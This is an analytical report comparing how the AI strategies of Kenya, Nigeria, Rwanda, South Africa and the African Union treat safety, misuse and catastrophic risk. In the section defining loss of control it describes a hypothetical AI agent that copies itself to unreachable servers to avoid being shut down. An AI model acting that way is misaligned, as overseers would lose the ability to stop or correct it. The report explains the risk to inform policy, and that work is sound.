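# Safety and Risk in the AI Strategies of Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, Compared with the African Union's

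## The five documents and what "safety" can mean in them

Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa each issued a national document on artificial intelligence (AI) between 2023 and 2025, explaining what they want from the technology and how they plan to deal with its hazards. The African Union, an organisation of 55 African states, adopted one for the whole continent in July 2024. All five documents focus mainly on economic and social development. They give less space to safety, and the word has more than one meaning in them.

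| Document | Issuing body | Date | Period | Standing in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwandan policy (National AI Policy) | Ministry of ICT and Innovation | April 2023 | No end date on the ministry's page | Government policy, not a law |
| Continental Strategy | African Union | July 2024 | 2025–2030 | Guidance for member states, not a treaty |
| South African framework (National AI Policy Framework) | Department of Communications and Digital Technologies | August 2024 | Provisional, pending a policy | Outline only; no policy in place |
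| Kenyan strategy (Kenya AI Strategy) | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy | March 2025 | 2025–2030 | Government plan, not a law |
| Nigerian strategy (National AI Strategy) | Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy | September 2025 | 2025–2029 | Government plan, not a law |

### How each text came about

Rwanda's AI policy is the earliest of the four national documents. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) developed it with RURA, the country's utilities regulator, according to the ministry's web page *Artificial Intelligence*. The policy has 14 recommendations in six areas. *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* (Hanyurwimfura, 2026) dates its approval to April 2023, but a later passage in the same chapter describes the policy as forthcoming. The chapter also names a different agency as the ministry's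 partner, but the ministry is the better source on authorship. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a survey of nine African countries with facts as of July 2026, also lists a Rwandan policy of 2023, so the year is secure.

Fifteen months later, on 18–19 July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council adopted the Continental Strategy in Accra, according to the acknowledgments in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). All member states have representatives on the Council. Amani Abou-Zeid, the Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, led the drafting. The implementation period runs from 2025 to 2030, according to *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, an international database of AI policies.

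South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies issued its framework in August 2024 as a step towards a policy. On 10 April 2026, the department published a draft National AI Policy (the South African draft policy) in the Government Gazette for public comment. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department's description of the draft as a "work-in-progress" and a "point of departure". The government has since withdrawn the draft, so this report compares the 2024 framework instead. The framework has the weakest standing of the five documents. Buza and Taha count seven countries in their survey that have adopted a national AI strategy or policy, and South Africa is not among them.

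The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) is dated March 2025, the month it was launched. In the foreword, the minister responsible, William Kabogo Gitau, presents it as a roadmap for making the country a regional leader in AI. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance and ethics are listed as "enablers" of these pillars, alongside talent and investment.

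Nigeria's strategy took the longest route to publication. About 120 Nigerian experts wrote a first version at a workshop on 15–18 April 2024, according to *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), a progress report from the government's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR). A fuller version, the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), followed in August 2024, marked "DRAFT" (the Nigerian draft). The minister, Bosun Tijani, announced the strategy's launch in Lagos on 15 April 2025, according to Ozibo's *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025), published the next day. The final text did not appear until 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy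 released National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025 - 2029*.

The final text dates from September 2025, but every access date in entries 30 to 73 of the reference list in the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) is 13 June 2024. Much of the reading for the strategy therefore predates even the Nigerian draft, which matters because the field changes quickly.

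### Strategy, policy, framework and law

A law is a text that a legislature passes and courts enforce. It can place duties on companies and set penalties for breaching them. A policy states a government's position on a subject and what it intends to do about it. A strategy is a plan with goals, projects, offices to carry them out and usually an end date. A policy framework comes before a policy and outlines its principles, so that officials and the public can debate them before the government commits itself.

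Governments use these labels loosely and do not always produce the documents in the same order. South Africa started with a framework and does not yet have a policy. Kenya started with a strategy that made a national AI policy one of its milestones. Buza and Taha report that this policy was still a draft under public consultation in July 2026. A separate AI bill had been before the Kenyan Senate since February.

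Nigeria's AI strategy is not a law, but some Nigerians wanted it made into one. In October 2025, soon after the strategy was published, TechCabal's *Why Nigeria's AI future depends on politics, not just policy* (2025) described it as "largely ministerial in scope", with legislators slow to act on it. The Guardian Nigeria's *Rep member, expert urge FG to legislate AI adoption in Nigeria* covers a university conference where Donald Ojogo, a member of the House of Representatives, and the consultant Awe Agboluga proposed that the federal cabinet submit a bill enacting the strategy by the second quarter of 2026 and that the National Assembly, Nigeria's parliament, pass it by the fourth.

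In March 2026, Emenike (2026), in *Tijani: FG Pushes Local Language AI Model, Expands Fibre Infrastructure*, reported the minister's statement that Nigeria's strategy was "no longer a draft" and that final approval from the National Assembly was expected within weeks. By July, no report had appeared of the government tabling the text or of a vote on it. Buza and Taha still describe the strategy as non-binding, and the AI bills they list are separate proposals, including one for a National AI Commission and one for a regulatory authority. The minister's own account had become more modest by April 2026, when he called the strategy a "living framework" whose role is to create alignment and signal direction, in his message in that month's NCAIR report.

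Approval alone would not have made the plan a statute. A Nigerian bill must pass three readings in the Assembly and then receive the president's assent. Sources differ on how far one bill that touches on AI has advanced. In ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026), Shuaib Salisu, chairman of the Senate committee on ICT and cybersecurity, describes a bill that would sort AI systems into four or five categories, with different deployment requirements for each. In July 2026 he said it was at its third reading and expected it to become law within weeks. Buza and Taha record only a first reading, in July 2024, and list the bill as still under consideration. Any duties on companies would come from this bill or a similar one, not from the strategy.

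The same holds in the other three countries. According to Buza and Taha, none of the four had a comprehensive AI law in July 2026. A lender in Nairobi or Kigali that ignored every recommendation in its government's document would break no law by doing so, though its conduct might be illegal under other laws. The Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, for example, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender in Lagos that lets software refuse loans must let applicants reach a human being and contest the result. That duty existed before the Nigerian strategy and would remain if the strategy were repealed. A strategy or policy can steer the government itself, including its budgets, its purchasing and the bills it drafts later.

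The Continental Strategy is a step further away from companies because it mainly addresses governments. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, as Nigeria did in November 2025 with the protocol on digital trade to the African Continental Free Trade Area, but a strategy is not ratified. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, by Akana and King'ori, calls the document a "guiding light" for countries developing national AI rules, which is a fair description of its force. In her foreword to the strategy, Abou-Zeid urges African countries to speed up its "domestication", meaning its translation into national plans and rules, but she cannot compel them to do so.

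### Three meanings of safety

In engineering, a safe product is reliable, meaning that it does what its maker promises and does not injure the people who use it. For example, a clinic might buy software that reads chest X-rays but was trained on images from hospitals with newer machines. If the software misses tuberculosis in the clinic's patients, it is unsafe in this sense, although nobody intended harm. The usual remedies are technical standards, testing, and conformity assessment, which checks before or during use that a product meets a set standard. One of the Continental Strategy's fifteen action areas, the adoption of technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems across Africa, concerns this kind of safety.

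Safety can also mean protecting people's rights and data. The harms are discrimination, surveillance, and the collection or exposure of personal information. Many of these concerns fall under "responsible AI", an umbrella term for AI that is fair, accountable, transparent, private and safe. Rwanda's ministry states its mission as making the country a "global innovator for responsible and inclusive AI", and responsible AI is one of the five pillars of Nigeria's strategy. The remedies are mostly legal, such as data protection authorities, complaints procedures and courts.

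Safety can also mean preventing catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential institutions. The concern is what the most powerful AI systems might do or help someone do, and the remedies also differ. Developers or public bodies test models for dangerous abilities before release, and someone has to be able to halt a system that turns out to be dangerous. Several countries outside Africa have set up AI safety institutes to do part of this work. These public bodies test AI systems and study their hazards, usually without power to regulate.

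These standards are worth distinguishing in practice because a system can meet one and fail another. Credit-scoring software may predict defaults accurately and never crash, yet violate borrowers' rights by using contact lists copied from their phones without consent. A chatbot may treat every user fairly, keep every conversation private, and still give competent help to someone who wants to make a nerve agent. A regulator who checked only for bias and privacy would have no reason to stop it.

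How often the word "safety" occurs in a policy document is therefore a poor guide to its contents. In the executive summary of the Continental Strategy, the phrase "safety and security issues in civil and military settings" introduces a passage on cyber threats, political disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fabricated video or audio), not catastrophic risk. The Kenyan strategy's table of key terms on pages 15 and 16 has twelve entries, from "algorithms" to "small language models", but none for safety. The nearest is "artificial intelligence governance", which the ministry defines as policies and practices for responsible, ethical and transparent AI, including risk management. That definition fits the protection of rights most closely, though it leaves room for the other two meanings of safety.

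### Advanced AI, loss of control and large-scale misuse

Advanced AI, also known as frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. An app that identifies cassava disease from a photograph is AI, but it is not advanced AI because it does only one job. The newest models behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT are advanced AI because the same model can write software, explain a contract and carry out a long task on a computer with little supervision. The term is narrower than "generative AI", which covers any model that produces text, images or other content. A small model that suggests replies to messages on a phone is generative AI, but it is far less capable than advanced AI.

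Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Suppose a company gives an AI agent the task of keeping a payment network running. Engineers notice that it is making harmful changes and try to shut it down, but the agent has already copied itself to servers they cannot reach and continues working from there. In an ordinary malfunction, someone can still switch the machine off. The X-ray software in the clinic, for example, stops being dangerous when the staff stop using it.

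Large-scale misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause widespread harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. A group might use a model to find weaknesses in the control systems of a national power grid, then cut off electricity to hospitals and water pumps for weeks. Better reliability would make such misuse more harmful, because the model is already doing what its users ask.

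The declaration of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 covers both hazards. According to Buza and Taha's summary, governments committed to developing shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including the development of biological and chemical weapons, which is misuse, and the evasion of human oversight, which is loss of control.

The line between ordinary and large-scale misuse is harder to draw. On page 14 of Kenya's strategy, the government warns of AI misuse "to launch automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns, or unauthorised surveillance", but does not indicate the scale, so the warning covers both kinds. An automated attack that empties a few hundred mobile-money accounts is a crime that the police know how to classify. The same technique would be large-scale misuse if it were aimed at the whole mobile-money system, on which a large part of the country relies for wages and food.

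## How the African Union's strategy sorts risks and what it asks of states

The African Union's Continental Strategy runs to 63 pages. The first chapter describes the state of AI in Africa and lists the main risks, the second sets out objectives and actions, and the third covers implementation. An annex summarises six earlier national strategies, including Rwanda's. Development takes up most of the space. The sections on public services, farming, health, education, start-ups, data and skills run from page 35 to page 51, while the section on minimising risk runs from page 51 to page 54.

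The African Union's strategy has two lists of dangers. The first, on pages 25 and 26, sorts risks mainly by what they affect, from the environment to African values. The second, on page 53, covers threats to safety and security and comes largely from a British government paper. The lists overlap only in part, and the strategy does not connect them.

### The four categories of risk

The environmental category covers carbon emissions from training and running AI systems, fresh water used to cool data centres, and electronic waste. "System-level" risks are bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy. "Structural" risks concern who gains and who loses as AI spreads. They include wider gaps between men and women, jobs lost to automation, unequal access to the technology, and generative models that infringe intellectual property.

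The most distinctive category, risks to African values, includes misinformation and hate speech that divide societies, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. For example, a company might train a model on recordings of traditional healers and sell its advice without crediting or paying their community. The African Union's strategy also warns that AI from outside the continent may undermine national sovereignty and Pan-African values. Many of these harms come from depending on technology that others built.

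None of the four categories includes ordinary malfunction, and X-ray software that misses tuberculosis would not clearly belong in any of them. A ministry that worked only from the risk list would miss two remedies for this kind of failure that appear elsewhere in the strategy. The strategy suggests that countries may need to regulate AI medical devices (p. 33) and proposes that education authorities validate AI tools before schools use them (p. 40).

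The strategy does not rank the risks by likelihood or severity either. A government that could fund only one project could not tell from pages 25 and 26 whether to start with election deepfakes or data centres' water use. The strategy mentions an "African AI risk profile" on page 59 as something the Union still needs the capacity to develop.

### Safety, security and military use

Section 2.4.4.2, on safety and security, defines AI systems as safe and secure if intruders cannot get into them, no data leak out, and someone promptly finds and contains any breach. This definition covers only information security, which is much narrower than the threats that follow. Software could meet it in full and still be used to spread large numbers of false stories during an election.

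The African Union then lists threats from generative AI in three groups:

- digital risks, such as cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, images of child sexual abuse and illegal surveillance
- risks to political systems, mainly synthetic media that erode public trust in government
- physical risks, as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems.

A footnote credits the list to the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, and much of the wording is the same. The African Union's list adds illegal surveillance, technology-facilitated gender-based violence and military systems; the UK assessment excluded military risks. The African Union's list omits "weapon instruction", the UK paper's term for AI that helps violent groups gather the knowledge for an attack, including one with chemical, biological or radiological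 weapons. This may be because the list follows the bullet points in the annex's summary, and weapon instruction appears only in the detailed assessment further down.

The choice of source also narrowed the list because the annex was only one part of a three-part report, and a discussion paper in the same set covered misuse and loss of control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The annex also looked no further ahead than 2025, on the grounds that the technology was moving too fast for a longer assessment. The Continental Strategy's implementation period began that year, so its main list of security threats was close to the end of the period it was meant to cover.

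The African Union's strategy covers military use in one paragraph, on page 54. It mentions autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and the wider "weaponisation of AI". It explains only one hazard step by step, escalation through false forecasts. Suppose one government's software misclassifies a neighbour's routine exercise as preparation for an attack, and the government moves troops to the border. The neighbour's software flags those troops as a threat and its army responds in kind, so each forecast provokes a reaction that makes it look correct.

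According to the African Union's strategy, African countries take little part in international talks on military AI, and the subject needs more research. In response, the strategy proposes an expert group, training for member states and a stronger African presence in those talks, but no limits on any weapon.

### Advanced AI and existential risk

In its executive summary, the African Union's strategy says that "advanced AI systems" make existing risks worse and harder to address. In the call for action on page 7, the African Union urges member states to develop rules for the safety and security of "advanced and complex AI Systems". The strategy defines neither phrase. "Frontier AI" appears only in a web address, in the footnote citing the British paper.

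The strategy mentions risks on the largest scale only once, on page 58, in the section on global governance. It recommends that the African Union Commission, the Union's executive body, lead Africa's participation in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. The strategy does not describe any such risks or ask national governments to act on them.

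A more practical proposal, on page 35 of the strategy, is an independent regional AI Ethics Board that would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. Review would come before development, which is earlier than most safety checks, but the board's reach would be limited. A laboratory in Nairobi that planned a large Swahili model might apply, but a company in California whose chatbot has millions of African users would have no evident reason to. The strategy does not specify whether the board could refuse an application. It also reports that Africa lacks the powerful computers needed to train large models, so few applicants would come from the continent.

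The strategy's closest passage to loss of control is a summary, on page 19, of a resolution that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Union's human rights body, adopted in 2021. The resolution called on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. The strategy includes it only as background, and human control is not among its guiding principles or actions. In the escalation scenario, the commanders make a bad decision because they trust the software, but they can still switch it off, so the scenario does not cover loss of control either.

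The strategy has no passage on loss of control itself, catastrophe, or the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

### What states and Union bodies are to do

The call for action addresses the Commission, member states, the private sector and development partners. Its two points for companies concern investment in AI and support for Africa's data, computing power, skills and research, and neither includes a request about safety.

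The African Union's strategy sets out a sequence of steps for governments on pages 32 and 33. A government should first enforce its existing laws, such as those on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and competition, and check whether they need amending. It should then look for gaps, for instance in the protection of gig workers or in standards for government purchases of AI. It should also write a national strategy after public consultation and adopt tools for assessing how AI systems affect people. The only impact assessment named in the African Union's strategy is from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

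The table lists the main safety actions, with the verb that the drafters chose for each.

| Action | Who is to act | Wording | Date of its own | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for advanced and complex AI systems | Member states | "Develop" | None | 7 |
| Review of existing laws, then of gaps | Member states | "will need to" | None | 32–33 |
| Independent bodies to oversee AI, enforce standards and provide redress | Member states, with support | "Support Member States to establish" | None | 34 |
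| Public registers of AI systems and incidents | Not named | "Adopt" | None | 35 |
| Rewards for people who find faults in AI systems | Not named | "Provide incentives" | None | 35 |
| Impact assessments before and after a system's release | Not named | "Adopt" | None | 52–53 |
| Stronger national cybersecurity | Not named | "Review and upgrade" | None | 54 |
| Research on short-, medium- and long-term risks | Commission | "Conduct" | None | 6 |
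| Conference on AI safety and security | Commission | "Host" | Every year | 7, 54 |
| Expert group on peace and security | Commission | "establish" | None | 7, 54 |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | Not named | "Designate" | 2025–2026 | 54, 61 |
| Advisory board on AI | Not named | "Establish" | 2025–2026 | 35, 61 |
| Regional AI Ethics Board | Not named | "Establish" | None | 35 |

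The proposal for independent oversight bodies would change the most for ordinary people. For example, someone refused a loan by an algorithm could complain to an institution with the power to enforce standards. But the action is only to "support" states in establishing these bodies, so it doesn't commit any state to creating one. The firmest sentence on safety, on page 53, is that the safety and security risks of machine learning "must be assessed on an ongoing basis", but it doesn't name anyone to assess them. Under the guiding principles, states and Union bodies "shall cooperate" to build capacity, but the word "shall" appears in none of the safety actions.

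Implementation has two phases. The first, in 2025 and 2026, is for starting every activity, setting up governance frameworks, writing national strategies and raising money. The advisory board and the centres of excellence are also planned for these years. A review follows in 2027, and the second phase, for core projects, starts in 2028. All fifteen objectives, including safety and security in the design, development and use of AI systems, have a target date of 2030. A government could therefore spend the first two years on preparation and still be on schedule.

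### Drafting, endorsement and standing

Work on a common African approach began in 2019, when the Union's committee of communications ministers met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to form a working group on AI. In November 2023 the same committee approved a conceptual framework for a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed that framework and told the Commission to speed up work on the full text.

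In April 2024 the African Union Commission held online consultations on four topics, one of which was risk and ethical governance. Akana and King'ori write that the consultations were also meant to raise awareness of AI's risks in Africa. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) was ready for validation in May. Ministers endorsed it in June, and the Executive Council adopted it in July, only about three months after the consultations.

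A task force of Commission departments, Union agencies, regional economic communities and United Nations bodies guided the work. The May draft credits UNESCO with technical and financial support, and the final text repeatedly draws on the agency's ethics recommendation and assessment methods. UNESCO's large role may help explain why the strategy covers ethics and rights more fully than the testing of powerful models. Staff from the Union's police cooperation body and its centre for research on terrorism, who have a professional interest in misuse, also contributed.

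More than 130 ministers and experts attended the online meeting of 11–13 June, and the endorsement was unanimous, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). Nthati Moorosi, the Lesotho minister who chaired the committee, asked for African needs to be considered in global efforts to address the "artificial intelligence alignment problem". This is the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and it is central to worries about loss of control. The strategy itself uses "Artificial Intelligence Alignment" only as a column heading in a table, where it means the fit between AI and Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan.

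The Executive Council adopted the strategy, which gives it political weight with every government in the Union. However, the African Union assigns member states "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national strategies and carrying those out (p. 60). The Union plans to follow their progress with a readiness index and a public web dashboard. A state that did nothing would score badly on the index but face no penalty under the strategy.

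### What the Union has done since

Most of the later action on AI risk has come from the Peace and Security Council, the Union's standing body for preventing and managing conflict. It held its first meeting on AI on 13 June 2024, the day the ministers' meeting ended. In *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, the Council asked the Commission for an advisory group, a study of AI's effects on peace and democracy, and frameworks for the responsible use of AI in military operations. It also requested a Common African Position on those effects, which would give African diplomats an agreed line in international talks. A separate position was to cover the law of armed conflict.

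The African Union's advisory group on AI first met on 6 March 2025, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025), a briefing from a research organisation in Addis Ababa. The briefing treats the group as the expert group that the strategy proposed. TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* reports that it has nine members. Itodo, who runs the Nigerian civic organisation Yiaga Africa, now chairs it. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group has a renewable four-year term and reports every six months. Its remit covers cybersecurity, misinformation and the ethics of military AI, but it can only advise, not regulate.

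In 2025 two political meetings raised AI's profile without adding much on safety. On 4 April, leaders meeting in Kigali issued the Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose stated aims are competitiveness, African leadership in trustworthy AI, and responsible AI design and governance. In May the Commission, Ethiopia and the Institute for Security Studies held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa. The resulting press release, the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), calls in its title for "Investment, Inclusion, and Innovation".

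The African Union Peace and Security Council returned to the subject in March 2025 and twice in 2026. On 9 March 2026, it discussed women's leadership against new threats, including AI and violence that technology makes easier (*Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1334 (2026)*). On 16 April, ministers voiced concern about cybercrime, disinformation and the possible weaponisation of AI. They also called for governance frameworks, possibly a charter, that follow international humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control" (*Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*).

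That phrase comes closest to a change in the Union's position. The 2024 strategy only reported a human rights resolution on human control, whereas the communiqué has ministers on a senior Union body calling for it themselves. The context is still armed conflict, where the usual concern is that a person, not a machine, should decide to use force. The communiqué does not extend the principle to civilian systems that might resist correction, and it contains nothing on catastrophic risk.

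The April communiqué also shows that much of the work remained unfinished. The ministers noted progress on a policy brief but asked the Commission to speed up both the study and the Common African Position, 22 months after the first request. They also directed it to "explore" an African centre of excellence on AI. The communiqué does not mention the annual safety conference, the Ethics Board, or the centre for AI safety and security that the strategy scheduled for designation by the end of 2026. Work on these may be under way, but the communiqué was the Council's main statement on AI that year, and eight months of the first phase remained.

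The ministers also asked the Commission to gradually introduce AI, including for "predictive analytics", into the Continental Early Warning System, which watches for signs of conflict. This request is in tension with the strategy, where false predictions of conflict are the only military hazard explained in any detail. The ministers attached a condition about ethical governance and limited capacity, but did not ask for a test of the forecasts' accuracy before anyone relies on them.

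The April meeting marked a smaller change than the title of Dersso and Habu's *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026) suggests. They read the meeting as the start of a shift from enthusiasm about AI to realism, but the June 2024 meeting had already requested frameworks for military AI. Amani Africa, where both of them work, had also credited the 2024 meeting with recognising the risks of rapid development without regulation. In 2026 the ministers put more stress on African control of the technology and on human control of weapons.

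### Criticisms and replies

Critics have written more about the strategy's legal force and its fit with other Union documents than about its list of risks. In an early response, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found critical gaps in areas such as international partnerships and data governance. The Union can answer that the strategy has a section on partnerships and leaves most data questions to the existing AU Data Policy Framework. Spiniello (2026) supports this reading in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, arguing that the strategy belongs to a wider set of texts that includes the framework and the Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. This reply is convincing for privacy and intrusion, which those texts cover, but weaker for the hazards of advanced AI, since the treaty dates from 2014.

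A more serious complaint is that the strategy is not binding. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) warns that African states will go on negotiating one by one with powerful regulatory blocs unless a binding arrangement makes the strategy their common baseline. A government acting alone could have little leverage when it asks a foreign developer for safety test results. The best defence of the Union's choice is that a non-binding text was available at once, although it gives African negotiators nothing to enforce. States adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, and it entered into force only in June 2023. An AI treaty that moved at the same pace from July 2024 would take effect in 2033, three years after the strategy ends.

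Another concern, which Amani Africa reported in 2025, is how the strategy fits with the separate white paper and roadmap on AI governance from AUDA-NEPAD, the Union's development agency. A year later Dersso and Habu still saw a risk of fragmentation and called for a single framework across the Union. In the Union's favour, its departments responsible for technology and security jointly convened the advisory group's first meeting. The Common African Position would be the natural place to reconcile the documents, but its completion has been delayed, so the criticism still applies.

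Dersso and Habu also list subjects that the Peace and Security Council should examine more closely: autonomous weapons and drones, the energy and water that AI consumes, jobs, and surveillance. The strategy is ahead of the Council on most of these, since its risk list begins with energy and water and includes job losses and unlawful surveillance. The criticism about weapons applies to the strategy as well. Amani Africa's 2025 briefing had already cited armed drones held by the Islamic State's West African branch, and jammed satellite navigation that reportedly affected flights in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Neither case necessarily involved AI, but both show armed conflicts in which more autonomous weapons could soon be used. The strategy's defenders can argue that the Union needed expert advice before it proposed any rules. But it has had an advisory group since March 2025,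 and the ministers were still waiting for the study in April 2026.

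## Which dangers the national texts name, and whether advanced AI is among them

The governments of Kenya and Nigeria write at length about the dangers of AI but give little space to the most capable systems. The Kenyan strategy covers lost jobs, unfair decisions, leaked data and automated cyberattacks, but has no passage on loss of control or catastrophe. The Nigerian draft of August 2024 includes "Existential Risks" in a chart without explanation. The evidence on the Rwandan policy and the South African framework is too thin to show whether either covers advanced AI.

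### A five-step scale

The scale below sorts passages by how specific they are and by how much the danger depends on how powerful the technology is. Word counts are a poor way to compare these texts because "risk" can refer to anything from a budget shortfall to human extinction.

| Step | What the passage contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General talk of risk | "AI brings risks as well as benefits" |
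| 2 | A named present harm | Loan software rejects women more often than men with the same income |
| 3 | A hazard that grows with capability | A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals attack banks |
| 4 | Loss of control or catastrophe | An AI agent evades shutdown, or a model helps someone make a pandemic virus |
| 5 | A hazard from step 3 or 4, tied to a specific action | A public laboratory tests models for hacking skills before their release |

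Biased loan software is at step 2 because a more capable model would not necessarily be more biased, and might be fairer. Hacking does become more dangerous as models become more capable. A weak model can write a convincing fraudulent email, while a stronger one can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and carry out the whole attack. A text can also reach step 5 without reaching step 4, if it sets out a response to cyberattacks but never discusses catastrophe.

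Two passages from the Kenyan strategy show how the scale works. On page 14, the government warns of the misuse of AI for automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance. This passage reaches step 3 because automated attacks become more dangerous as models improve, but it doesn't reach step 4 because the government doesn't describe catastrophic harm. The government then promises "frameworks that safeguard against such threats", which is too vague for step 5. On page 71, however, it plans a task force on AI-specific threats within a proposed national cybersecurity centre. Together, the two passages put Kenya at step 5 for cyberattacks.

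The other passage, on page 59, belongs at step 2, although a keyword search for "loss of control" would put it at step 4. The full phrase is "potential loss of control over critical AI data", and the subject is Kenya's reliance on foreign data centres. The government lists exploitation of data, privacy breaches, dependence on foreign AI and threats to national security among the possible results. For example, a Nairobi hospital could lose control of its patients' records if it stored them on servers abroad and the company that owns the servers used the records without permission. The company could still switch off every AI system involved.

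Job losses are at step 2 here because both governments present them as a result of adopting AI, and existing software can replace factory workers. This placement is less clear than the others, since more capable AI could replace more workers, which would suggest step 3. Moving job losses there would not change the highest step that either text reaches.

| Text | Step 1: general risk | Step 2: present harm | Step 3: grows with capability | Step 4: loss of control or catastrophe | Step 5: tied to an action |
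|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan strategy | "Unintended negative consequences" (p. 19) | Job losses, bias, privacy breaches, unequal access (pp. 20–21) | Automated cyberattacks and disinformation (pp. 14, 60) | None | Task force on AI-specific cyber threats (p. 71) |
| Nigerian draft | "Potential pitfalls" of rapid progress (p. 45) | Job losses, bias, loss of privacy (p. 37) | Cybersecurity risks, misinformation and manipulation (p. 47) | "Existential Risks", as a label only (p. 47) | None in the risk chapter (pp. 45–52) |
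| Rwandan policy | Risks that need "ethical principles and precautions" (ministry's web page) | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| South African framework | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

"None" means that nothing was found in the text or chapter named in that cell, while "not assessed" means that no check was made. The Nigerian entry at step 4 is generous, because this scale counts a bare label as a mention even if readers learn nothing about the hazard from it.

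### Kenya's eight public concerns

On pages 20 and 21, the Government of Kenya sets out eight "key concerns of its citizens" that the strategy is meant to address.

| Concern | What the government describes |
|---|---|
| Labour disruption | Automation of jobs in manufacturing, farming and services, while many young people are already out of work |
| Digital divide | Benefits that reach only a small part of the population and widen the gap between town and country |
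| Data sovereignty and privacy | Misuse of personal data, unauthorised access, and extraction of Kenyan data by large technology companies |
| Ethics, human rights and trust | Bias, discrimination, invasive surveillance, and public suspicion of developers' motives |
| Regulatory preparedness | Laws that are inadequate for AI and may fall further behind it |
| Local innovation | Kenyans who only consume AI made elsewhere, and skilled people who leave the country |
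| Public services | Discrimination in services that the state delivers with AI |
| Sustainable development | Heavy energy use and long-term damage to natural resources |

None of these concerns requires advanced AI. A county government using a simple scoring program could discriminate against bursary applicants, and a call centre could replace half its staff with a chatbot far weaker than the newest models. Large language models, the technology behind such chatbots, appear in the list only under sustainable development, where the concern is their energy use.

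Regulatory preparedness comes closest to a hazard that grows as AI becomes more capable. The government warns that regulation may fail to keep pace with AI, which could allow "potential misuse and harm". The danger comes from the speed of the technology, but the government does not specify the harm, so the passage stays at step 1. The warning could apply equally to undetected bias in hiring software and to an AI agent that nobody can stop.

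The concern about local innovation is that Kenya will have too little AI of its own. Much of the strategy responds to this concern, and the government's wish to compete affects how it describes danger in the rest of the document.

The list reflects how the drafters gathered evidence. They interviewed officials and specialists, held focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey that drew responses from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties. People at every town hall worried about misinformation, privacy, and the effect of AI on critical thinking and creativity (p. 47). Survey respondents worried mainly about ethics, privacy and security (p. 48). Focus groups repeatedly raised the country's dependence on foreign data centres, and some participants warned that too much regulation could hold back small companies (p. 46).

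People consulted in this way tend to raise harms they have met or can easily picture. A teacher might describe a pupil who no longer writes her own essays, but is less likely to mention that a model could help someone design a virus unless the organisers bring it up. The absence of such hazards from the eight concerns is therefore weak evidence that Kenyans would dismiss them.

Some of the people interviewed did ask for a wider discussion. According to the summary on page 46, several saw a need "to define AI safety in the context of the Global South". The strategy doesn't provide that definition. It comes closest on page 81, where one measure of progress is a fall in reported incidents of "unsafe or harmful AI behaviours", such as data breaches and privacy violations. The wording leaves room for other incidents, but both examples concern people's data. An official compiling the figures would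 know to count a leaked patient database but would have no guidance on whether to count an AI agent that ignored an instruction to stop.

### Kenya's table of challenges

The table on pages 59 and 60 comes from an analysis of Kenya's strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges. Its five entries are data governance, labour market disruption, global regulatory pressure, competition in AI technology, and cybersecurity together with false information.

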